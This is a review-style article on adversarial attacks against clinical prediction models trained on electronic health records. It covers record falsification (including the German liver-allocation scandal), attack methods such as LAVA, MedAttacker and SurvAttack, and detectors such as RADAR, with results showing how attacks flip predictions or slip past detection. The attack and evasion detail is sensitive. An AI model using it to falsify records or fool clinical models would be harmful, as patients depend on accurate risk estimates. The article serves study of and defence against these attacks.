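# Data preprocessing, data augmentation and adversarial training as defences for clinical prediction models on electronic health records

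## What does it mean to attack or defend a clinical prediction model?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's stored history of visits: diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, vital signs, laboratory values and notes. A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses this record to estimate a risk, such as the patient's chance of dying in hospital. Doctors, insurers and the bodies that ration scarce treatment may act on that estimate. Researchers have known since the spam filters of the early 2000s that small, deliberate changes to a model's input can make its output badly wrong. Much of the later work concerned images. The same problem is harder to handle in health records, because they consist largely of codes and missing values, and because the people who write them sometimes have a stake in their contents.

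### The record as a model receives it

*Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues) represents a patient's history as a sequence X = [X₁, X₂, …, Xₜ] with one entry per visit. Each entry is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the part of the record they come from.

One part consists of medical codes. A code is a symbol from a fixed list, such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and it is either in a visit or not. Here is an invented patient, a woman of 71:

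- March 2021: E11.9 (type 2 diabetes), I10 (high blood pressure), metformin
- November 2022: E11.9, I10, I50.9 (heart failure), furosemide
- February 2023: E11.9, I50.9, N17.9 (acute kidney failure)

The visits are kept in order, but the codes within each visit can be listed in any order. If the dictionary held only these six symbols, in the order E11.9, I10, I50.9, N17.9, metformin, furosemide, the model would receive (1,1,0,0,1,0), then (1,1,1,0,0,1), then (1,0,1,1,0,0). Real dictionaries contain thousands of symbols, so nearly every entry is zero. A zero is also ambiguous, because a patient can have a condition that isn't recorded. High blood pressure (I10), for example, is missing from the last visit, most likely because nobody wrote it down.

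The other part is a grid of measurements over time. These are the first six hours of her last admission:

| | Hour 0 | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 112 | 108 | 110 | | 104 | 101 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 98 | | 102 | | | 107 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.9 | | | | 37.4 | |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 2.1 | | | | | 2.4 |

Most models need a number in every cell, so missing values have to be filled in. Razmi and colleagues used a version of MIMIC-III, a research collection of intensive-care records, with 19 measurements over 48 hours, or 912 cells per patient. They filled each gap with the average over all time points, then rescaled each measurement to a common range. If the average is the patient's own, the four empty creatinine cells above become 2.25, and falsifying one of the two real readings also changes those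 four cells.

Several kinds of model can make predictions from such data. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Both usually need the history summarised in a single row, for instance as the number of times each code occurs and the latest value of each test. Recurrent networks process the visits in order and carry information from one to the next. The best known for health records is RETAIN, which also computes attention weights for each visit and each entry to provide an explanation with the prediction. Transformers relate all the codes in a history to one another at once, and most of those built for health records use the codes but not the grid.

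### Attacks and budgets

A perturbation is any change to the model's input, whether random, mistaken or chosen to do harm. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model's output wrong. The perturbation budget defines "slightly" as a number, the most change an attacker is allowed. For codes, the natural budget is a count of changes, so deleting heart failure from the invented patient's last two visits counts as two changes. For the grid, the budget can cap the change to any one value, say at 0.1 standard deviations, or the sum of all the changes.

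The first cap lets an attacker change all 912 cells slightly at once, while the second favours a few large changes. Razmi and colleagues penalised the sum of the changes, reasoning that many entries in a record are zero or filled in and carry little information, and that some measurements affect the outcome more than others. Neither cap measures how plausible a change is to a clinician. A small cap on changes to an image roughly means that a person sees no difference, but deleting one code from a health record can seriously misrepresent the patient's condition.

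A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. For example, a nurse who re-enters a value and watches the risk score change is carrying out a small black-box attack by hand. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

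All of this concerns a finished model. In a poisoning attack, someone instead corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, conclude from earlier experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to do this, however large the training set. A defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other. The two attacks overlap when a hospital retrains a model on its own records, because an entry falsified to change a prediction then becomes part of the training data.

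### Who alters a record, and why

The clearest documented case of people falsifying entries to change a clinical prediction comes from Germany and does not involve machine learning. Germany allocates donor livers by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which predicts death within three months from blood measurements of bilirubin, creatinine and clotting. Because dialysis distorts creatinine, the score uses a fixed value of 4.0 mg/dl for any patient with at least two dialyses in the past week, according to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*. A false report of dialysis therefore replaces the patient's measured creatinine with this fixed value.

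Some doctors made use of this. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that auditors examined all 24 German liver programmes for 2010 and 2011 and found systematic, deliberate misstatements at four centres, including about laboratory findings and the need for dialysis. A court acquitted the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen in 2015 because the acts were not punishable at the time, and prosecutors appealed. *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier, 2021) attributes the falsifications to the shortage of organs, rivalry between centres and steep hierarchies, and finds that money was not a major reason. The staff who treated the patients could also enter data in the allocation database, and few other people understood the entries well enough to check them. In the terms used above, this was a white-box attack, since the people responsible knew the formula, with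 a budget of a few entries.

Financial incentives matter more where diagnosis codes set payments. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) described upcoding, the practice of choosing whichever codes pay best, as arguably already an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms. They added that an attacker could pick codes that are each truthful but together yield an abnormally high payment. Their experiments were on medical images, so their argument about codes rests on analogy.

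US payment data show how hard it is to tell such an attack from ordinary coding habits. Private Medicare plans are paid more for patients whose diagnosis codes produce a higher risk score. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress, estimates in *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission Releases Report to Congress on Medicare Payment Policy* (2026) that heavier coding makes these scores about 4% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare, even after an official correction. Buck's *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (2026), a memo for a group that lobbies for the private plans, cites a government analysis that puts the gap at 1.5 to 2%. The causes include both fuller documentation and fraudulent data, which often cannot be separated using the available data, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). Both change a prediction model's inputs without the patients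 becoming any sicker.

Many alterations to health records are not malicious. Someone types 24 for a creatinine of 2.4, or one clinic codes every old diagnosis at every visit while another codes only the reason for the visit. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, also make documentation mistakes that are hard to detect. According to *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), AI coding assistants raise the billing level of visits by 8 to 13 percentage points with no attacker involved.

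Other motives are easy to imagine but poorly documented. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on health-care AI, suggests that patients might hide a stigmatised condition or exaggerate their illness to move up a surgery list, that practitioners might steer a model towards unnecessary treatment, and that insurers may have the strongest financial incentive. The survey cites real prosecutions for billing fraud, but its case for attacks on models rests mostly on incentives. Abtahi and colleagues likewise label their poisoning scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents".

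*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that adversarial examples usually come from the people who develop or validate models and so do not occur in real clinical settings. That judgement rests on research papers published up to March 2023. The review did not search for incidents, and a successful attack would be hard to notice. Evidence from other fields suggests what a real attack might look like. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no optimisation. The German doctors used similarly simple methods. The documented threat is therefore people falsifying entries that feed a score they understand,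 while the use of a search algorithm to attack a hospital's neural network remains hypothetical. Worst-case attacks are still worth studying because they put an upper limit on the damage that honest mistakes of the same size can do.

Adversarial attacks are only one of eight concerns that Balendran and colleagues found under the word "robustness" in 274 papers. The others are accidental changes to the input, missing data, wrong labels in the training data, imbalanced data (few deaths among many survivors, for example), the choice of features, the way a model is specified and trained, and the shift to new hospitals or populations. Accidental input changes were the most studied, at 27% of the applications. The papers considered adversarial attacks only for deep learning, and about 90% of the work on attacks used images. None of the papers therefore tested logistic regression or boosted trees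 against an attacker, although both are common for tabular clinical data.

### What training minimises, and how a defence changes it

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average error smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_n, y_n)$$

N is the number of patients in the training data, xₙ is the record of patient n, and yₙ is that patient's outcome, for example 1 for death and 0 for survival. θ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the predicted risk gets further from the outcome. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

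Adversarial training puts a second problem inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{x' \in S(x_n)} L(\theta, x', y_n)$$

S(xₙ) is the set of all versions of the record that the budget allows, including the unaltered one, and x′ is any member of that set. The inner maximisation searches the set for the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

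Suppose the invented patient died and the model had given her a risk of 0.8. Her loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Suppose also that the budget allows one deletion, and that the most harmful one, removing heart failure from the last visit, lowers her predicted risk to 0.3 and raises the loss to 1.20. Adversarial training uses this higher loss instead of the 0.22 used in ordinary training, which pushes the model to predict a high risk from her other entries. After the model is adjusted, the most harmful deletion may be a different code, so the search has to be repeated.

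The outcome yₙ stays fixed when the record is altered. This is right for a falsified record, because deleting a diagnosis doesn't change the patient's health. But another patient, who has no heart failure and a lower risk, may have an accurate record identical to the altered one. A model trained to give less weight to the missing code will overestimate that patient's risk. This is one way to understand the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that NIST calls inherent.

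Preprocessing is everything done to a record before it reaches the model, such as scaling, binning, grouping codes and filling in missing values. As a defence, it is meant to remove harmful changes to the record. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic records to the training data, so that the model learns from an average over many changes. Adversarial training trains the model on the most harmful permitted version of each record, and searches for that version again as the model changes. Adversarial examples made once, against an early version of the model, and then added to the training set are data augmentation, even if a paper calls this adversarial training.

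"Adversarial training" has a second, unrelated meaning in the clinical literature. The adversary is another neural network, trained to predict a patient's ethnicity (in work on removing bias) or hospital (in work on aligning data between sites) from the main model's internal representation of the patient. The main model learns to make that prediction fail. This is also a minimax problem, but the training doesn't search for harmful changes to a record, and success at hiding the hospital is no evidence that the model's clinical prediction would hold up if a code were deleted from the record.

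Adversarial training, in the sense used here, was still largely a proposal for these models in 2023. By then, Razmi and colleagues had attacked RETAIN's explanations and partly restored them with a denoising autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a record to look like a normal one. They ended their conclusion by suggesting modifying the models themselves and exploring data preprocessing, data augmentation and adversarial training. They did not say which of these three they expected to work.

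## How few changes to a record flip a prediction?

In published experiments, altering about 27 of a patient's 912 measurements, or five of roughly 85 diagnosis codes, flipped a substantial share of a neural network's predictions. Success rates depend heavily on what each experiment allowed the attacker to change, so they mean little unless those limits are also known.

### A few measurements

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) looked for the measurements in which a small error would change a prediction, so that clinicians could check them more carefully. They used 37,559 series of intensive-care measurements from MIMIC-III, in the same 912-cell format that Razmi and colleagues used later. Their model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that learns which information to keep from earlier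 hours. It predicted death in hospital. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 91% of the time.

The white-box attack adjusts the values in the grid to push the model towards the opposite prediction. It also penalises the total amount of change, so changes that contribute little return to zero. A larger penalty leaves fewer but larger changes.

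Sun and colleagues attacked only records that the model had classified correctly. For more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive, changing 3% of the cells (about 27 of 912) changed the prediction to death. No change exceeded 0.15 on a scale from the lowest value in the data (0) to the highest (1). If heart rates ranged from 40 to 140, that would be at most 15 beats per minute.

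Turning a prediction of death into one of survival was harder. The easier direction, from survival to death, is also the one with a documented motive, since the German transplant doctors made their patients look sicker. It may be easier partly because this model already produced many false alarms. Only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did so.

The attack changes these 27 cells after the researchers have filled the gaps in the grid, so they do not correspond to 27 falsified entries in the record. It can alter one filled-in cell and leave the rest alone, whereas someone who typed a false result into the record would shift all of that measurement's filled-in cells together. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of what a person at a hospital computer could achieve.

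### Five codes

Codes can't be changed by small amounts in this way. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced *LAVA*, a white-box attack on coded histories. It combines how strongly the prediction depends on each entry with how much attention the model gives that entry, then selects a few changes that are unlikely to attract notice.

Against attention-based models, LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the patients with the highest predicted risks go on to fall ill. After the attack, the model's list of high-risk patients would have been close to useless. Researchers later used LAVA's altered records to test detectors.

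An attacker outside the hospital would rarely have the model's parameters. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that needs only the risk score. The attack leaves out visits and codes in turn to estimate how much each contributes, and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to improve its choice of which positions to change. At each chosen position, it tries the permitted substitutes, at most ten codes from the same clinical category, and keeps the one that changes the score most.

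In one example, a patient with 23 codes over six visits had a predicted heart-failure risk of 0.70. Replacing three codes lowered it to 0.33. Alcohol abuse became a related alcohol code, low back pain became a neck complaint, and chronic airway obstruction became a form of chronic bronchitis. None of the three is a heart diagnosis, and the original code for alcohol abuse still appeared in two later visits, so a clinician skimming the altered record would have little reason to question it.

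The main experiment used insurance claims, with test sets of 1,848 patients for heart failure, 1,686 for kidney disease and 1,431 for dementia. The attacker had access to 20 of each patient's visits, about half the average history, and could make five substitutions. The target models were RETAIN, SAnD (a transformer) and HiTANet, which emphasises the timing of visits. The table gives the share of each test set for which the attack overturned a correct prediction.

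| | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD | Average | Average with random substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% | 11.83% | 0.99% |
| Kidney disease | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% | 14.55% | 1.25% |
| Dementia | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% | 15.30% | 1.21% |

The denominator includes patients the model had already misclassified. If a model had classified 80% of patients correctly, 12% of the test set would be 15% of its correct predictions.

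The heart-failure data also provide a standard case for thinking about defences. Visits in these data contain 4.24 codes on average, so an attacker who can alter 20 visits can reach about 85 codes. With up to ten substitutes for each code, the attacker has up to about 850 possible single substitutions and far more combinations of five. Five substitutions change about 6% of the codes within reach, or 3% of the average patient's full history of about 164 codes.

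Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA against RETAIN. It overturned 12.34% of predictions for heart failure and 10.85% for kidney disease, more than MedAttacker did. For dementia, it overturned 11.39%, compared with MedAttacker's 14.68%, even though LAVA had access to the model's parameters and MedAttacker did not. An attacker with full access can make any change that an outsider can, so LAVA must have missed harmful changes in the dementia data. A method adapted from attacks on text also beat MedAttacker in three of the nine combinations of disease and model. These success rates are therefore minimums, and a better search within the same budget would overturn more predictions.

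### Whether transformers resist better

Ye and colleagues' results only partly support their recommendation to build risk models from transformers. They base it on heart failure and dementia, where MedAttacker overturned less than 5% of the predictions of SAnD, a transformer, and considerably more of RETAIN's. On kidney disease, however, it overturned 12.93% of SAnD's predictions and 8.84% of RETAIN's. Random substitutions also overturned about three times as many of SAnD's kidney predictions as RETAIN's (1.90% against 0.59%), so the weakness is not specific to MedAttacker. HiTANet, the most vulnerable model on all three diseases, also contains a transformer.

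They attribute the difference to recurrent networks accumulating errors from one visit to the next, while transformers process all visits in parallel, but they did not test this explanation. They also do not report each model's accuracy before the attack, which could matter a great deal because only a quarter of the patients had the disease in question. A model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would be right about 75% of them, and no attack could change its predictions. SAnD may be more robust on two of the diseases, or it may simply have given more one-sided predictions there, so these results are a weak reason to choose a transformer as a defence.

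### When any code will do

The models in Ye and colleagues' experiment were probably much harder to fool because substitutes had to come from the same category. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks without any such clinical rule. The target was an LSTM that predicted heart failure from diagnosis codes, using data with 7,314 patients and 4,130 different codes. With up to six changes per record, the five attacks succeeded on 84% to 94% of test records.

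Their own method, FEAT, reached 94% with an average of 20 model evaluations and about a third of a second per patient. It shortlists positions using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly and in which direction each entry influences the output. It then tries changes at those positions, returning most often to the promising ones. Three of the other methods also reached 94%, which suggests that the model depended on a few codes that were easy to find.

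The gap between 94% and MedAttacker's 12% on heart failure can't all be due to the choice of codes, because the two experiments also used different patients and models, and Bao and colleagues allowed one more change. But the choice of codes matters for defence. An attacker who can use any of 4,130 codes may insert a diagnosis that makes no sense for the patient, and a plausibility check might catch it. MedAttacker's substitutions would be harder to catch this way, but they would not affect a model that received only the category of each code.

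### Reversing a ranking

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked survival models, which estimate how long a patient has before some event, in this case acute kidney injury. Hospitals could use such models to decide who needs attention first, so the order of the patients matters as well as the individual estimates. The usual measure of that order is the concordance index:

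$$C=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all comparable pairs}}$$

Suppose patient A develops kidney injury on day 2 and patient B on day 6, while patient C leaves the study on day 4 without it. A should rank as more urgent than both B and C. B and C are not comparable, because nobody knows whether C developed the injury on day 5 or never. A model that ranks A first scores 1. If someone alters A's record so that A ranks last, the score falls to 0, even though the other two records are unchanged. Random ordering would score about 0.5.

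SurvAttack is a black-box attack that adds, removes and replaces codes in a patient's record. It favours changes that shift the predicted time a lot but keep the record similar overall. A new code must be closely related to one already in the record, and the two must often occur together in real patients. This excludes, for example, replacing type 2 diabetes with type 1, since hardly anyone has both.

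Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked four survival models by altering the records of 3,549 patients, from a dataset of 77,809 hospital patients with an average of 66 codes over five visits. The concordance index fell from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08, which means the models ranked patients in almost the reverse of the correct order. Random changes reduced the index only from 0.71 to 0.64 for CoxCC and from 0.69 to 0.56 for DeepSurv, two neural versions of the classic Cox survival model.

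Such a collapse requires a powerful attacker, who can alter every patient's record and knows the true outcomes. SurvAttack makes the 2,984 patients with no recorded kidney injury look more urgent and generally makes the 565 who did develop it look less urgent. Up to 1.7 million pairs contain one patient from each group, against about 159,000 pairs among the 565, so reversing the order of the two groups reverses most of the ranking. When the 565 patients were compared only with each other, both models ranked them barely better than chance before the attack, and the index then fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for CoxCC and from 0.55 to 0.41 for DeepSurv.

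SurvAttack also has no limit on the number of codes it changes. Instead, a neural network converts the original and altered records into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists must be at least 0.90 (identical records score 1). Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that counting changes is too crude because some codes carry far more information than others. That is a fair objection to MedAttacker's limit on changes, but the similarity threshold permits extensive rewriting. In their case study, SurvAttack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes and the similarity was still 0.96.

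The network that computes the similarity learned its encoding from a survival-prediction task, and the paper reports no check by clinicians. The diagnosis that SurvAttack added most often, in 12.4% of attacks, was a heart attack, which a doctor who knew the patient would probably notice. MedAttacker's budget of five substitutions and SurvAttack's similarity of 0.90 are different kinds of limit, so their results can't show whether survival models are more fragile than classifiers.

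### Which changes do the harm

In all three of Ye and colleagues' datasets, deliberately chosen substitutions flipped about twelve times as many predictions as random ones. A hospital that tested its model by making five random substitutions in each record would find about 99% of predictions unchanged, but would learn little about the effect of substitutions an attacker would choose. Training on randomly altered records has the same problem, because few of the alterations are harmful.

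Some honest mistakes, however, are systematic. A typing error may affect any entry, but a clinic that habitually records one condition under a neighbouring code gets the same entry wrong for many patients. If the model is sensitive to that entry, the habit could do as much damage as a deliberate substitution.

The experiments show that a few changes can be enough to flip a prediction. The attacks limit or penalise the amount of change, so these results do not establish that all harmful changes are sparse. A defence that checks only for one or two conspicuous entries could miss an attacker who spreads smaller changes across the grid of measurements.

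Attacks often target recent entries. Sun and colleagues found that most of the sensitive measurements were in the last hours before the prediction. SurvAttack made 63% of its additions, 52% of its removals and 55% of its replacements in the last of five visits, perhaps because that visit contained more codes. In the case study, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes (77%) and received seven of the 11 changes (64%), so its share of the changes was no larger than its share of the codes. Changes to drug codes were more concentrated, with 75% of additions in the last visit.

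Older entries can matter too. In Sun and colleagues' data, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be more sensitive at earlier hours. In two patients examined closely, overestimating sodium several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while overestimating it at the final hour pushed the prediction towards death. The model may have treated rising sodium as a bad sign, which would explain why the same error had opposite effects at different times. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes another attack on MIMIC-III, built around such patterns over time.

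Access to older visits also helped MedAttacker. Against HiTANet on heart failure, letting it reach 40 visits instead of 20 raised its success rate from 23.05% to 31.33%. Tripling the budget to 15 substitutions raised the rate almost as much, to 30.52%. Protecting only the latest visit would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, and restricting who can edit old entries may help as much as limiting the number of edits.

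### Newer models, fewer attacks

The models in these experiments are now several years old. Newer foundation models are trained on the histories of large populations and then used for many prediction tasks. CoMET, for instance, was trained on 118 million patients from a database that pools records from 310 health systems (*TWICE*, 2026). No one appears to have published an attack on the medical codes that such a model takes as input yet.

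A budget of five changes may mean something different for models such as ETHOS, which reads a history as a sequence of tokens, the units in which language models process text. According to *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), the ETHOS software splits diagnosis codes into meaningful parts and replaces each measurement with its decile, the tenth of the training values into which it falls. Replacing a code with a close relative may therefore change only one token, and a small error in a laboratory value changes none unless it moves the value into another decile. Half of the training histories in that work are longer than 337 tokens, and the longest has 221,352.

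None of the attacks on health records described above targeted boosted trees or logistic regression. The closest published attacks are on tabular foundation models, which predict from a single row of features per patient or case. These models receive labelled example rows along with the new case, and usually need no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) found that they are vulnerable to altered inputs. Altered rows made using these models also fooled random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. An attacker could therefore prepare changes on a public model and use them against a hospital's own model.

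*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) does include both. In it, AI agents audit models that predict death in intensive care, using 12,395 test records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The models use six vital signs, age and sex, but no medical codes.

Tabular foundation models also give attackers a new target, the example rows they are given. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests an attacker who alters no records, including the patient's, and only selects which genuine, correctly labelled cases the model receives as examples.

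## What do explanation-based and reconstruction-based defences achieve?

The first defences for clinical prediction models leave the model unchanged. They check each record for signs of tampering just before the prediction, or rebuild it to remove unusual changes. In the published experiments, the best of them flagged most altered records but also many genuine ones. Most of the simulated attackers knew nothing about the defence.

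### Explanations as a warning sign

An attack that flips a prediction by changing a few entries usually also changes how much each entry contributes to that prediction. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Watson and Al Moubayed) uses these changes to detect altered records, measuring each entry's contribution by its SHAP value.

Suppose a model gives the average patient a 20% risk of death. Knowing only that a patient has heart failure raises the risk to 50%, knowing only that she takes furosemide raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 80%. Heart failure adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 40 points. Furosemide adds 10 or 30 points, which averages 20. Together they account for the 60 points between 20% and 80%. For a record with M entries, the general formula is:

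$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of entry i, S is any set of the other entries, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the entries in S are known. With 62 entries there are more than a billion billion such sets, so Watson and Al Moubayed approximate φᵢ using the model's gradients.

They trained RETAIN to predict death using MIMIC-III and high blood pressure using Henan-Renmin, a dataset of 110,300 patients with 62 examination and test results. They attacked both models with LAVA, which changes a few influential entries in a record, and trained a small neural network to tell the SHAP values of original records from those of altered ones. They also tried autoencoders, which learned to compress and rebuild the SHAP values of original records, so a large rebuilding error would suggest an attack. For comparison,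 they used kernel density, an older method that checks whether the model's internal representation of a record lies far from those of known records.

| | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's accuracy on original records | 81% | 73% |
| RETAIN's accuracy after LAVA | 43% | 44% |
| Detection accuracy, small neural network | 77% | 81% |
| Detection accuracy, autoencoder | 65% | 53% |
| Detection accuracy, variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% |
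| Detection accuracy, kernel density | 67% | 67% |

The small network misjudges about one record in five, whereas guessing would misjudge one in two if half the test records were altered.

Watson and Al Moubayed describe their approach as attack-agnostic, meaning that it also detects attacks absent from its training data, but they tested this only on chest X-rays. The small network was 99% to 100% accurate on the attack it had trained on and only 46% to 58% accurate on a different one, while the autoencoders stayed between 77% and 88%. On health records, the only version that beat kernel density was the small network, which had failed to carry over to new attacks on X-rays. Even the autoencoder versions need some attacked examples, because a separate classifier learns from attacked and clean examples how large a reconstruction error should count as suspicious.

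Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the lower accuracy on records partly to the LAVA attack, which shifts SHAP values less than attacks on images do. An attacker could also search for changes that flip the prediction while keeping the SHAP values almost the same. Watson and Al Moubayed propose studying such an attack but did not run one.

### Rebuilding the record

*RADAR*, a detector published by Wang, Tang and colleagues in 2020, checks the record itself instead of the explanation. It is a recurrent autoencoder that processes the 48 hours of measurements forwards and backwards, compresses them, and rebuilds the whole grid. It trains only on unaltered records, so it learns to produce normal ones. When it is given an altered record, its output tends to be closer to normal than the input was.

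RADAR then applies three tests:

1. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt record, either added up over all 912 cells or taken from the cell where it is largest.
2. Prediction divergence compares the mortality model's outputs for the two versions. It averages the two outputs, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The result is 0 if the outputs agree and at most 0.69. Predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.3 would give 0.21.
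3. Prediction uncertainty uses only the rebuilt record. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. A predicted risk of 0.95 gives 0.20, and a risk of 0.5 gives the maximum, 0.69.

A record counts as altered if it exceeds the threshold on any one test. For the third test, which was new, Wang and colleagues expected attacked records to give uncertain predictions after rebuilding, perhaps because an attack pushes a record just across the boundary between two predictions and rebuilding pulls it part of the way back.

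The evaluation of RADAR used MIMIC-III measurements from 3,177 patients who died and 30,344 who survived. The attacked model was an LSTM that identified 70% of the deaths, and 54% of its predictions of death were correct. With thresholds that let 95% of unaltered records pass, RADAR detected more than 90% of altered ones. Of RADAR's three tests, the uncertainty test contributed most. MagNet, an earlier detector for images, uses only the other two, which is why RADAR did much better.

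Wang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack. The ordinary version is similar to Sun and colleagues' attack, including its penalty on the amount of change. The enhanced version adds a reward based on a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on the altered record, which was meant to keep altered records within the distribution of genuine ones. But this reward depends only on the distance between the patient's original and altered records, so it acts as a second penalty on the amount of change. The table gives averages for successful attacks, with each measurement scaled from 0 to 1.

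| Attack | Total change | Largest single change | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on change | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| Penalty on total change | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| The same, enhanced | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| Penalty on largest change | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| The same, enhanced | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

A total change of 0.524 is equivalent to moving one measurement by about half its range. The enhancement reduced the total change in both cases but brought the distributions closer in only one. When Wang and colleagues compared attacks of the same size, the enhanced ones flipped more predictions and evaded RADAR more often.

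The 90% figure also depends on the size of the change. In the detection tests, the attack continued until the change passed a set bound, from 0.5 to 1.5, even if the prediction had already flipped. If these bounds refer to the total change, as their size suggests, the larger ones are well above what an average successful attack needs. An attacker who stopped as soon as the prediction flipped would be harder to detect. The attack also didn't use RADAR's autoencoder or its three tests, so the results don't show how well RADAR would work against an attacker who knew about them.

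### Reversing flagged predictions

RADAR can also pass the rebuilt record to the mortality model in place of the original. On attacked records, this repair alone raised accuracy by more than 10%. Accuracy rose by more than 60% when Wang and colleagues instead reversed the model's prediction for every record RADAR flagged.

That rule suits an experiment with two possible outcomes in which the attack has flipped the model's prediction for most of the flagged records. It would be risky in a hospital, because an attacker who knew the rule could make a record look odd without changing the model's prediction, and the defence would then reverse a correct prediction.

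On unaltered records, the rule left accuracy the same or slightly improved it. This is possible only if the model had already misclassified at least half of the unaltered records that RADAR flagged. Wang and colleagues explain the result similarly, suggesting that misclassified patients tend to be outliers or to lie close to the boundary between predictions. RADAR therefore partly detects unreliable predictions, which could be useful to clinicians, but an unreliable prediction isn't evidence that someone has tampered with the record.

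### When the attack targets the explanation

RADAR was much less effective against an attack that changes the model's explanation but not its prediction. Razmi and colleagues, from the same research group, altered records to attack RETAIN in this way. For the invented patient in the first section, such an attack might keep the predicted risk of death at 0.8 while shifting the explanation from her creatinine to her temperature. A doctor who relied on the new explanation might look for an infection and pay less attention to her kidneys.

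The attack starts from a target explanation, for example the average one for patients with the opposite prediction. It searches for a small change to the record that brings its explanation close to the target. If the prediction flips, the algorithm halves the weight on the explanation and doubles the weight on keeping the prediction until the original prediction returns. These corrections tended to leave the record near the boundary between the two predictions, where a detector could notice it. Razmi and colleagues therefore added a "confident" version that keeps the prediction a set distance from the boundary.

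RADAR detected 100% of ordinary adversarial examples against RETAIN but far fewer of those designed to leave the model's prediction unchanged. With a well-chosen version of this attack, two-thirds of the altered records escaped detection (Razmi Marani, 2023, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks*, a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments). This is understandable because two of RADAR's three tests depend on the prediction.

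Razmi and colleagues propose a defence that uses the same autoencoder as RADAR, but as a denoiser. It rebuilds every record and takes the explanation from the rebuilt version. They compared it with SmoothGrad, a method from image analysis that averages the explanations for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. They used 50 copies of each record. The altered values remain in every copy, whereas an autoencoder can replace a sudden spike with a value that fits the neighbouring hours.

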